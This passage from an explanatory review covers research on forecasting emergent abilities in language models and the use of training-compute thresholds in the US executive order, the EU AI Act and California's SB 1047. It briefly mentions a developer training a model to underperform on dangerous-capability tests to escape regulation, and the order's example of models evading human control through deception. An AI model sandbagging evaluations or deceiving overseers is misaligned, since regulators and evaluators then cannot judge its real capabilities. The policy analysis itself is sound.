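Du and colleagues argued that the improvement in Brier score before the threshold was not evidence of ability. On a test with four options that are correct equally often, a model that always answers A with complete confidence gets an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that gives each option a 25% probability gets 0.75, half the first score, though neither model has learned anything about the questions. Only scores below 0.75 therefore show progress on the task.

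Du and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the LaMDA results in the mirage paper, where the Brier score had made the jumps disappear. By their estimate of what guessing would score on each of the four tasks shown, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing. The estimate depends on an assumption about how the published scores were scaled, so it is not conclusive, but it shows that a score can improve smoothly while the relevant ability does not. Another group had found smooth progress on BIG-bench by tracking the probability the model assigned to the correct options. Du and colleagues replied that the wrong options were also becoming more probable, and that the probabilities of correct and wrong options diverged only late in training.

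The resulting curve is flat at first and then bends gently upward. This bend is less dramatic than the leaps reported in 2022, but it does not depend on strict scoring. A separate group at the University of California, Berkeley, also found it on MMLU and Commonsense QA when they measured probabilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that metric choice explains some reported cases but not all, because researchers have since seen sharp changes in continuous measures and inside single networks during training.

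A threshold in loss does not correspond to a fixed model size, because a smaller model trained on more data can reach that loss before a larger one does. Du and colleagues cite Meta's LLaMA-13B, which outperformed GPT-3 on MMLU with a thirteenth of the parameters and less compute because it was trained on more tokens and better-filtered data.

A regulator also could not simply write a loss of 2.2 into law, because the number depends on the training text and on how the developer divides text into tokens. Measuring every model's loss on one shared text would help, but the results would still depend on which text was chosen. Lourie and colleagues used a question-answering test called CoQA to compare models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. At a given loss, models trained on one collection seemed to do better on the test when the researchers measured loss on ordinary web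 text, but models trained on the other seemed to do better when they measured it on computer code.

### Forecasts made in advance

Smooth metrics are useful for safety if they help predict what a larger model will do. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine in 2024 that the mirage paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show abrupt improvement, or when, so the abilities "are still unpredictable". Wei had said in 2023 that a smooth metric would be very valuable if it could forecast a larger model's score on a strict metric, but that he had seen no substantial evidence that one could.

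OpenAI had published one successful forecast in March of that year. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted its new model's results on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It registered the predictions before training had finished. The fitted formula was

average of −ln(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

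where C is training compute and α and k are positive constants. It has the same form as the model that Schaeffer and colleagues used, in which the logarithm of accuracy follows a power law even when accuracy itself appears to jump.

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. The report shows the forecast for the third-easiest group, which was very accurate. The other forecasts were nearly as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

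The method was limited to forecasting how an existing ability would grow. Very low pass rates are hard to measure, so OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once, given many attempts. The same report gives a counterexample, the betting task hindsight neglect, on which performance had fallen as models got larger until GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities remained hard to predict.

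OpenAI did not publish enough detail for others to repeat the work. Hu, Liu and colleagues developed an open version in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023). Their method keeps sampling answers to a problem until one or two are correct, then divides the number of correct answers by the number of attempts. With up to 100,000 attempts per problem, it can detect success rates of around one in 100,000, which an ordinary test would record as zero.

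Researchers trained models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to forecast the performance of a model with 2.4 billion. On HumanEval, they predicted a pass rate of 5.987%, and the actual rate was 5.990%. With a second set of models trained on different data, they predicted 4.40% and the result was 4.28%. On Emoji Movie, a BIG-bench task that asks for a film title from a row of emoji and is a standard example of emergence, they predicted 0.31% and the result was 0.26%. The small models were therefore already improving as they grew, at a task they seemed unable to do. But the largest model had only 1.6 times the parameters of the next largest and used about 2.6 times the compute, so the forecasts did not extrapolate far.

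Some tasks did not follow the formula even with this finer measurement. Hu and colleagues tried eight tasks in which the model had to pick up a deliberately odd pattern from examples in the prompt. On five of them, success rates rose smoothly but outpaced the formula by a growing margin, so a forecast based on small models would have been too low for larger ones. The other three were so difficult that the smallest models' success rates could not be measured.

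Hu and colleagues also proved that a chain of steps cannot explain this acceleration. If each step improves according to the scaling formula, the whole task improves more slowly than the formula predicts as models grow, because the hardest step increasingly limits it. Barak's account of multi-step tasks can explain why a score stays near zero and then climbs, but these five tasks need a further explanation. Hu and colleagues suggested that larger models may switch to a better internal method, but called their evidence for this superficial.

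### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

Repeated sampling doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, because a model that guesses will soon be right by chance. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), written by the mirage paper's three authors and six others, examined these tests separately. It used five families of models and twelve well-known tests, and followed each question through the steps that lead from loss to accuracy.

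The model first assigns probabilities to everything it could write next, including the correct answer. The test software then keeps only the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. It marks the question right if the correct option has the highest probability.

The link to training compute weakened between the first probability and the final accuracy score. On ARC Challenge, a science exam, the logarithm of the first probability had a correlation above 0.75 with compute on about 90% of the questions. After the rescaling, only 40% of the questions had a correlation that high, and the conversion to accuracy lowered that share further. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the correlations weakened in the same order across most of the other tests and model families.

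The cause was the probability that models give to the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a four-option question a probability of 40%. It answers correctly if it splits the other 60% evenly among the three wrong options, at 20% each, but incorrectly if it puts all 60% on one of them. Predicting the result therefore requires knowing how scale changes the probabilities of both the correct answer and particular wrong answers. The changes among wrong answers do not cancel out when researchers average over many questions.

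This finding qualifies the mirage paper's advice to use continuous metrics for forecasting. The Brier score is continuous, but it also depends on the probabilities assigned to the wrong options, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that using it did not restore the lost relationship with compute. They suggested fitting a separate trend to every wrong option on every question, but had not shown that this would work. For a given probability on the correct answer, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

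Developers can sometimes forecast results on such a test. Meta closely predicted Llama's performance on ARC Challenge, but that prediction covered only the overall score of a single family of models.

### Forecasting an ability before it appears

None of these forecasts dealt with the case that most concerns regulators, in which every existing model performs at chance and the next one might do better. Snell, Wallace and colleagues, the Berkeley group that had also found thresholds under continuous metrics, attempted such a forecast in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). Their method relies on the observation that fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a particular task, makes the ability appear in weaker models. The more examples they used, the weaker the model could be.

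They took saved copies of an open model, OpenLLaMA, with 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned them on different amounts of task data. For each amount, they fitted a line that is flat at first and then rises as loss falls, and recorded the loss at which it bends. They described how this point moves with the number of examples D by the formula

E(D) = k × (ln D)^α + C

where k, α and C are constants fitted to the results. They then extended the curve down to the handful of examples that fit in an ordinary prompt. The result is a prediction of the loss at which a model will begin to show the ability without fine-tuning.

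The researchers checked the predictions against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OpenLLaMA, which had acquired the abilities by the end of training. On all four tests, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true value. They then removed the best of the small models from the fit to see how early a prediction could succeed. The table gives the compute of the first model to show each ability, divided by the compute of the strongest model needed for a successful prediction.

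| Test | Subject | How far ahead the forecast worked |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | academic exams | 4.3 times the compute |
| GSM8K | mathematical word problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times |
| Commonsense QA | everyday reasoning | 1.9 times |

Snell and colleagues noted that these distances are far shorter than the thousandfold gap in OpenAI's forecast, which concerned an ability the smaller models already had.

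The experiment gives another reason not to tie an ability to a fixed amount of compute. Two versions of OpenLLaMA differed only in their training data, but the second began to do better than chance on MMLU at a higher loss, with loss measured on the same text for both. The forecasting method correctly predicted which version would improve first.

In a harder trial, Snell and colleagues used Meta's Llama 2 models and APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. Even the 70-billion-parameter model solved only 0.16% of them. The method predicted that the ability would most likely appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. No Llama 2 model of that size existed, so they could not check the prediction.

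A safety team would also need worked examples of the dangerous task and would have to train models to perform it. Snell and colleagues cautioned that fine-tuning may be less informative for AI agents, which have to combine many skills. They also said they did not understand why fine-tuning moves the point at which an ability appears.

Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoided training new models by comparing about 100 public models from many developers. They found that a small number of underlying capability measures accounted for performance across many tests, and that model families differed mainly in how efficiently they turned compute into these capabilities. Several supposedly emergent abilities followed a smooth S-shaped curve that researchers could predict from smaller models, and they could predict GPT-4's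 performance as an agent from simpler tests. These findings make forecasting easier, but they also make compute alone a weaker guide to capability, since two families can reach the same capability with different amounts of compute.

### Abruptness and unpredictability

The mirage paper defined emergent abilities by two properties, sharpness and unpredictability, and participants in the debate have often treated evidence about one as evidence about the other. The paper mostly tested sharpness, by rescoring answers from existing models, and did not forecast how a larger, untested model would perform. The loss thresholds that Du and colleagues found are evidence that some of the sharpness is real. They are less useful for prediction, because finding a threshold requires training a model past it.

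OpenAI's HumanEval forecast and the 2024 study of multiple-choice tests are about predictability. In the multiple-choice study, scores were hard to predict even without a sudden jump, because the probability that models assigned to each wrong answer kept shifting. Performance on the five accelerating tasks of Hu and colleagues improved smoothly but still did not fit the standard formula. Snell and colleagues, by contrast, were able to use weaker models to predict a sharp bend in performance.

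A smooth curve helps a regulator anticipate a harmful result only if the metric it plots can predict that result. For abilities on which models still scored at chance, Snell and colleagues could confirm forecasts across at most about a fourfold increase in compute, which is less than the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds.

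## 2023–2024: The United States and the European Union set compute thresholds

Governments began to regulate AI models by training compute while researchers were still disputing whether the jumps in ability were real. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order with a threshold of 10^26 operations, and by December EU negotiators had a draft of the AI Act with a threshold of 10^25. Two arguments supported such thresholds, one of which depends more on the science than the other.

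The correlation argument is that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and that more capable models can do more harm. It depends only on a general tendency, which scaling laws and most test results support, and it holds whether abilities grow smoothly or in jumps. The surprise argument is that a model larger than any before it may have dangerous abilities that nobody predicted, so someone should examine it before release. This argument depends on forecasts being unreliable, because if tests on small models showed what a large one could do, developers could prepare for most of the dangers before training it.

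### The surprise argument in *Frontier AI Regulation*

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) used both arguments. Its 24 authors came from universities, policy institutes and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and did not necessarily endorse every claim in it. The paper addressed "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models capable enough that they could severely endanger public safety, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The authors did not think any existing model was that dangerous, but they worried about the next generation. Since nobody could say which model would be the first to have such abilities, they wanted rules for every model that might.

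"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" called the main obstacle to regulation the Unexpected Capabilities Problem, which is another name for the surprise argument. It cited the sudden improvements collected by Wei and colleagues as evidence.

They gave two further reasons to expect surprises. General-purpose models can attempt more tasks than anyone can test, and users keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release, such as asking it to reason step by step or connecting it to a search engine. These reasons apply to models of any size, so they support testing and monitoring in general more than they support a size threshold.

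A company also cannot design safeguards against an ability it doesn't know about, and if it discovers the ability after others have downloaded the model, it cannot take the model back. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for access, and within a week users had posted the parameters on several websites.

Anderljung and colleagues also answered the mirage paper, published a few months earlier. Like Wei, they argued that strict measures are often the ones that matter, since people judge a self-driving car by how often it crashes. They added that a smooth measure helps with forecasting only if researchers choose the right one in advance. For example, a wrong answer to a mathematics problem might count as nearly right because the number is close or because the model made only one mistake in its working, and the two choices lead to different forecasts.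 They defended the claim that abilities are unpredictable, which is enough for the surprise argument, but left open whether abilities appear suddenly.

The paper applies the surprise argument most directly in a proposed safety standard against large jumps between models. A regulator could limit each new model to some multiple of the compute used for the largest model already known to be safe, with an allowance for better algorithms. Under another proposed standard, developers would predict a model's abilities from smaller versions before training it, although such forecasts are unreliable according to the surprise argument. The paper called for more research on them.

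An appendix to the paper considers using a training compute threshold, for example 10^26 FLOP, to decide which models to regulate, because training compute correlates with the breadth and depth of a model's abilities. The paper presents this as one option and makes no firm recommendation. The approach has two weaknesses, according to the paper. Better algorithms would make models below the threshold steadily more capable, so the paper suggests lowering the threshold by a formula, much as American law adjusts sums of money for inflation. Someone could also download an open model trained with slightly less compute than the threshold and continue training it past that point.

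They argue for examining models before release because their capabilities can be surprising, and for using compute to choose which models to examine because it correlates with capability.

### Executive Order 14110

The American order (Federal Register, 2023) covered many subjects, including privacy, critical infrastructure and the government's own use of AI. Its compute thresholds appeared in reporting rules aimed at what it called "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through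 deception.

This definition depends on what a model can do, which is hard to establish before the model exists. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to define technical conditions for reporting and to update them regularly. Until then, the reporting duties covered:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations
- any model trained with more than 10^23 operations, mainly on biological sequence data (such as DNA or protein sequences)
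- any computing cluster in a single data centre, networked at more than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second for AI training

A cluster of that speed would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days, if it could run at its theoretical maximum. At 40% of the maximum it would take about a month.

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies developing such models, or intending to, had to tell the government about their current and planned training runs, who held the finished parameters, and how they protected both from theft or tampering. They also had to report the results of any red-teaming, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous behaviour. The reporting provisions did not require companies to run these tests and set no limit on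 training. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, Heim and Koessler (2024) still expected the order to encourage testing, because a company with nothing to report would look irresponsible.

The lower threshold for biology has a different basis from the general one. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, cites MegaSyn, a program that designs molecules for new drugs. When researchers set it to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical weapons. MegaSyn is not a large general-purpose model, and the danger was foreseeable from what it was built to do. Anderljung and colleagues had left specialised models out of their proposal partly because such dangers are foreseeable.

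Compute thresholds may not suit biological tools at all. Heim and Koessler point out that these specialised tools generally need about a hundredth as much compute as general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to include them would cover many developers. Few researchers had studied scaling laws for such tools, and data quality seemed to matter much more for them. The Institute for Law and AI's paper adds that a regulator may struggle to verify how much of a model's training data was biological.

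In September 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed a rule to put the reporting duties into effect. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the U.S. Code. In a further order (Federal Register, 2025), he told White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under the revoked one.

### Article 51 of the EU AI Act

European negotiators added a category to the AI Act for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Their *GPAI Compromise proposal* (2023), dated 6 December, included a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which the final Act kept. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, the provisional agreement borrowed elements of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That law also uses a numerical threshold, requiring platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks.

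One of the two ways a model can enter the category is by having "high impact capabilities" under Article 51(1)(a), which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Training compute serves as evidence for this capability test, since Article 51(2) presumes that a model meets it if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

To rebut the presumption, a provider must argue that its model "exceptionally does not present systemic risks", wording quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. The burden is on the provider, and the word "exceptionally" suggests that few will succeed. Heim and Koessler still valued the provision because some models above the threshold will turn out to pose little risk.

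Article 51(1)(b) gives the Commission its power to designate models below the threshold, which it can use on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. It must take into account the criteria in the European Union's *Annex XIII* (2024), which include:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or related figures such as estimated cost, time or energy use
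- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- its capabilities, including its autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Annex presumes to be high if the model has at least 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

Several of these criteria have little to do with size. The European Commission says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for the models behind AI agents. A modestly sized model could also qualify because many people and businesses depend on it.

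Crossing the threshold matters particularly for open models, because the Act exempts free and open-source models from some documentation duties only if they don't pose systemic risk. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that developers may find it harder to take the required measures after an open release, so they may need to assess and reduce the risks beforehand. This resembles the reasoning in *Frontier AI Regulation* that a danger discovered after release may be impossible to contain.

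### Why 10^26 and 10^25

The order's reporting provisions give no reason for choosing 10^26. Anderljung and colleagues had mentioned the same figure three months earlier, as perhaps more compute than any model had yet used, though the drafters may not have taken it from them. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* puts 10^26 at roughly five times the compute used for GPT-4.

The European Commission explains that the 10^25 threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, and that training a model of that size cost tens of millions of euros. Privacy-Web's *Hoe worden AI-modellen voor algemene doeleinden gereguleerd*, a Dutch guide to the rules, gives the correlation argument as the reason for the threshold. Lawmakers seem to have had little discussion of particular models when they chose it. TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*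 reports that, according to the Commission, lawmakers had not considered whether the figure would apply to GPT-4 or Google's Gemini.

Heim and Koessler listed the models above each line as of July 2024:

| Threshold | Models above it |
|---|---|
| Order 14110, general: 10^26 operations | None officially reported |
| Order 14110, biology: 10^23 operations | One, by an outside estimate |
| AI Act: 10^25 FLOP | Inflection-2, officially reported; GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Inflection-2.5, by outside estimates |

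They thought there might be a handful more above the European line. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was one.

The American threshold therefore applied only to future models, while the European one also covered the leading models already on sale. Heim and Koessler argue that models larger than any yet trained are the most important to include, because they may have dangerous abilities that are hard to predict. They say that including today's largest models is more cautious and lets governments check companies' safety claims. The argument that larger models may have unexpected abilities fits the American figure better, while the argument that compute correlates with capability fits the European one.

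Neither threshold came from the research on emergence. All the abilities and techniques that Wei and colleagues listed had appeared below both thresholds, and nobody had shown that danger begins at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. A much lower threshold would have covered far more developers. Only two models had used more than 10^23 FLOP in 2017, but over 200 had by the time the Institute for Law and AI's paper appeared.

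### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler made the fullest case for using compute in this way. They accepted that compute is a poor measure of risk but argued that it is the best available measure for deciding which models to look at first.

Much of their case is practical. Compute is a single number that a developer can easily calculate. The developer knows it early, so a law can require precautions, such as protection against theft, while training is still under way. Outsiders such as cloud companies can verify the number without seeing the training data or the model's design, because they already record how many hours customers use their chips. For a given training method, a developer cannot easily avoid the threshold by using less compute, because the model would be less capable.

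Training cost also rises with compute, so a compute threshold leaves out most small companies and universities. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million. The estimate covers only chip rental for the final training run, at a price they called optimistic, which helps explain why the Commission's figure for 10^25 is higher. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 had cost "much more" than $100 million to develop.

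Their main reservation is that compute is linked to risk only indirectly. More compute tends to mean lower loss, lower loss tends to mean greater capability, and greater capability tends to mean greater risk. Each link is imperfect, and the errors accumulate. For example, if each link were linear with a correlation of 0.8, and nothing else connected the quantities, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8^3, or about 0.5. The link between capability and risk may be the weakest, because risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself.

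They therefore concluded that cruder measures should carry lighter and more reversible duties. A compute threshold can justify making a company notify the government, test its model and assess the risks, but the test results should determine which safeguards the model finally needs. A company might have to guard a large new model closely at first, but it should be able to relax those precautions if the model proves harmless.

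By this standard, the American order's rules for large models were close to ideal because they dealt mostly with reporting. The AI Act goes further by requiring providers to reduce systemic risks and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Heim and Koessler thought this acceptable if the code of practice that spells out these duties made the safeguards depend on test results.

A regulator could instead skip the filter and rely on capability tests alone. The Institute for Law and AI's paper argues against this because evaluators use different methods, thorough testing is expensive, and a developer might train its model to do badly on a known test for dangerous abilities to escape regulation. Above all, a test that fails to find an ability can hardly prove that the model lacks it. This problem also affects the system that Heim and Koessler recommend. If large models can have abilities that nobody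 thought to look for, a company may relax its safeguards too soon because its model passed every test.

The filter can also miss models. Fine-tuning and other improvements after the main training stage can raise a model's performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, although fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to total compute. At the upper end, that is more than the difference between the European and American thresholds. Heim and Koessler replied that these improvements also help larger models, so the order of models from weakest to strongest should change little. They suggested that regulators could set the threshold about ten times lower as a safety margin. By then, there was already disagreement over whether size is a good enough sign of risk even for a first filter.

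*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reaches much the same conclusion about filters, and pays more attention to the law. It warns that companies may find creative ways to count their compute or move their data centres to countries with looser rules, and that the industry had no standard method for measuring compute. It also argues that compute could matter in court even without a threshold. Judges in negligence cases, for example, often ask whether the harm was foreseeable. A developer that had spent heavily on a very large model would know that more compute generally brings more capability, and might struggle to argue that misuse was unforeseeable, even if nobody had predicted the specific ability involved.

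### Raising or lowering the threshold

A fixed threshold soon goes out of date, and how to update it depends on which of the two arguments is used. If the aim is to cover all models above a certain level of capability, as the correlation argument implies, the threshold should fall as algorithms improve. The Institute for Law and AI's paper cites research finding that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, performance that took 10^25 FLOP would take 10^24 about two and a half years later.

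If a threshold is meant to cover models larger than any that people have experience with, it should rise over time. Once developers and governments have studied many models above a threshold and found them safe, they have less reason to expect surprises from the next one of the same size. According to Heim and Koessler, the compute used for the largest models was growing about fourfold a year, which is enough to go from 10^25 to 10^26 operations in about 20 months.

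Lowering the threshold brings in start-ups and universities that may struggle to comply. Raising it to exempt them means accepting more risk, because better algorithms will have made the exempted models more capable. Heim and Koessler suggested that a law could tie the threshold to the largest current model, for example by setting it at a tenth of that model's compute, but they still wanted regulators to be able to adjust it.

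Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary "to reflect the state of the art", taking account of developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission can change the number or add other thresholds. Heim and Koessler thought the mention of hardware might rest on a misunderstanding. Cheaper computing allows more companies to reach 10^25 FLOP, but it does not change what a model trained with that amount can do.

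The Act defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models, which suggests that the threshold should rise as those models grow. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. The Commission's published version of Article 51, as in force on 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25.

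## 2024: California's vetoed bill and the case against size as a proxy for risk

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047, which used the same 10^26 threshold as President Biden's executive order. The order's thresholds had mainly triggered reports to the government, while Wiener's bill would also have made developers write safety plans, submit to audits and hold back dangerous models. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, partly because he objected to regulating models by size.

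### What the bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to "covered models". A new model would have qualified if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The cost condition could have been stricter. At the rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed, 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, so a model would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied, and more if computing prices fell. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operations threshold, but apart from inflation adjustments, only the legislature could have changed the $100 million threshold.

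Under a separate rule, someone who fine-tuned a covered model became the developer of a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out a weakness in an earlier version of this rule in its June analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). Leaked figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI told customers that they could start changing a model's behaviour with 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, about one 65-millionth of that training data. A stranger could therefore make a safe model unsafe with very little computing, and the original developer would still be responsible for the result. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee safety over such a wide range. The final bill required "reasonable care" instead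 of the June version's "reasonable assurance", which eased this problem but did not remove it.

The bill was concerned with "critical harms". These were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, similar losses from a lightly supervised model doing something that would be a crime if a person did it, and other harms of comparable gravity. The developer of a covered model had these main duties:

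- before training, to protect the model against theft and misuse, to be able to shut it down completely, and to publish a safety protocol that included a testing procedure
- before release, to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, to keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and to take reasonable care to add safeguards
- to withhold the model if it posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm
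- from 2026, to hire an independent auditor every year
- to report safety incidents to California's Attorney General within 72 hours

If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, and up to 30% for later violations. For the cheapest covered model, the first penalty could reach about $10 million.

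An earlier draft of the bill let developers exempt a model by certifying that it had no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that developers had to decide this before training, when there was no model to test. The committee removed the exemption, reasoning that it made little sense to excuse some models when the bill treated all models above the threshold as inherently risky. The bill as passed therefore had no equivalent of the European rule that lets a provider argue its large model is harmless.

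### Supporters, opponents and the veto

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The Assembly passed it 49 to 15, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener), which lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research, among the bill's supporters. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, called his support a "tough call", according to Fortune (2024).

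The other large AI companies were divided. Anthropic (2024) told Newsom in a letter that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and the version it had asked for, and that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain. OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), OpenAI wanted a federal framework instead, and Wiener replied that its letter did not criticise a single provision. ThePrint reported that Google and Meta also raised concerns.

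Some of the opposition came from Wiener's own party. After the legislature amended the bill in August, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote in a letter that they still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill". In its *Floor Alert* (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce preferred a national approach. In June the Chamber and its allies had also complained that the bill regulated AI technology rather than its high-risk applications.

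In his veto message, Newsom (2024) similarly objected to basing a threshold on the cost and number of computations rather than on a system's actual risks. Smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones, or more so, he argued, and a law that left them out could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards even to basic functions if a large system performed them.

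These objections call for different remedies. The law should cover more models if small ones can be just as dangerous, but fewer models, or only certain uses of them, if large ones often do harmless work. The veto made neither change, although Newsom pointed to more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks that he had signed in the previous month. He accepted that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and announced that AI experts would help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

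The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that the bill required developers to determine whether a model was safe to release, and placed no limits on how customers then used it. This answers the complaint about basic functions, because a company using a covered model to summarise emails would have had no duties under the bill, but it doesn't answer the complaint about small models.

### Hooker's case against compute thresholds

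Much of the scientific case against thresholds had appeared two months before the veto. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Sara Hooker (2024) argued that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed number to work. At the time, Hooker led the research arm of Cohere, a company that develops language models. Cohere turned her essay into a policy primer, *The Limits of Thresholds*.

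She first argues that small models increasingly beat large ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, did better than Falcon 180B, with 180 billion, and Cohere's Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM, which had 176 billion. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, the best average score among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

These comparisons use parameters, which can exaggerate differences in training compute. Falcon's developers trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens and Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion, so the 6ND rule gives roughly 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon and 7 × 10^23 for Llama. Falcon had more than 22 times as many parameters but used only about five times as much compute. It still performed worse, so Hooker's point holds in a weaker form. The models were also released at different times. *Abandon compute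 thresholds at your peril*, published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer the month after the veto, replied that the leading language models at any given time had consistently been those trained with the most compute. Those leading models are the ones that matter to a regulator looking for the first model with a new ability.

Hooker attributed the progress of small models to better data and to changes made after the main training stage, neither of which a compute threshold measures. Developers who remove duplicates and poor text can reach the same performance with fewer tokens, and so with fewer operations. After the main training stage, they can teach a model to follow instructions, train it on the outputs of a stronger model, or give it search tools and longer documents to read, and most of this adds little to total training compute. Later training can also reduce risk, but two models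 with the same training compute fall on the same side of a threshold even if only one of them has had safety training.

Different kinds of model also need very different amounts of compute. Models for biology, images and computer code generally use less than general language models. Multilingual models need more because the languages compete for the same parameters. A single threshold could therefore penalise a developer for serving speakers of more languages. Separate thresholds would help, but regulators would have to set and update each one, and developers could exploit the boundaries between them. Hooker noted that a developer could avoid the lower threshold for biology in Biden's order by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data. Galactica-120B, a model trained on scientific material, could work with biological sequences even though they were not its main training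 data.

Her essay also lists gaps in the definition of training compute. The laws did not say how to count the compute for a model that combines several separately trained models, or for one that several developers work on in turn. Regulators can fix these drafting problems, as the European Commission partly did in its 2025 guidelines.

Hooker also argued that justifying a threshold scientifically would require showing how risk changes with compute, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting anything but loss. Even scaling laws are often based on fewer than 100 models, because each data point requires training one. She concluded that there was little scientific support for using exact amounts of compute to sort models by risk.

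*Frontier AI Regulation* had argued from the same evidence that governments should examine the most advanced models because nobody can predict their abilities. Hooker argued that this unpredictability also prevents anyone from choosing a sensible threshold. The two positions are compatible if a threshold only marks where to start looking. Unpredictability rules out the claim that danger begins at 10^26 FLOP, but it is not a reason to ignore the models that go furthest beyond past experience. The choice of 10^26 over, say, 3 × 10^25 therefore has to rest on cost and convenience.

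Hooker proposed replacing fixed thresholds with relative ones. Each year, a regulator would score models on several measures, at most one of which would be compute, and examine the top 5–10%. She compared this to the European Union's poverty line, which is 60% of median income and so moves as incomes change. Such a rule would keep the regulator's workload predictable, but it would select the same share of models each year regardless of how many were dangerous. Developers also could not know before training whether their model would be selected, so the rule would lose one of the main practical advantages of a compute threshold.

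### The threshold as a screening test

A compute threshold, like a cheap medical screening test, is meant to identify which cases need a more expensive examination. It can produce false positives, which are harmless models above the threshold whose developers spend money on unnecessary precautions, and false negatives, which are dangerous models below the threshold that nobody examines.

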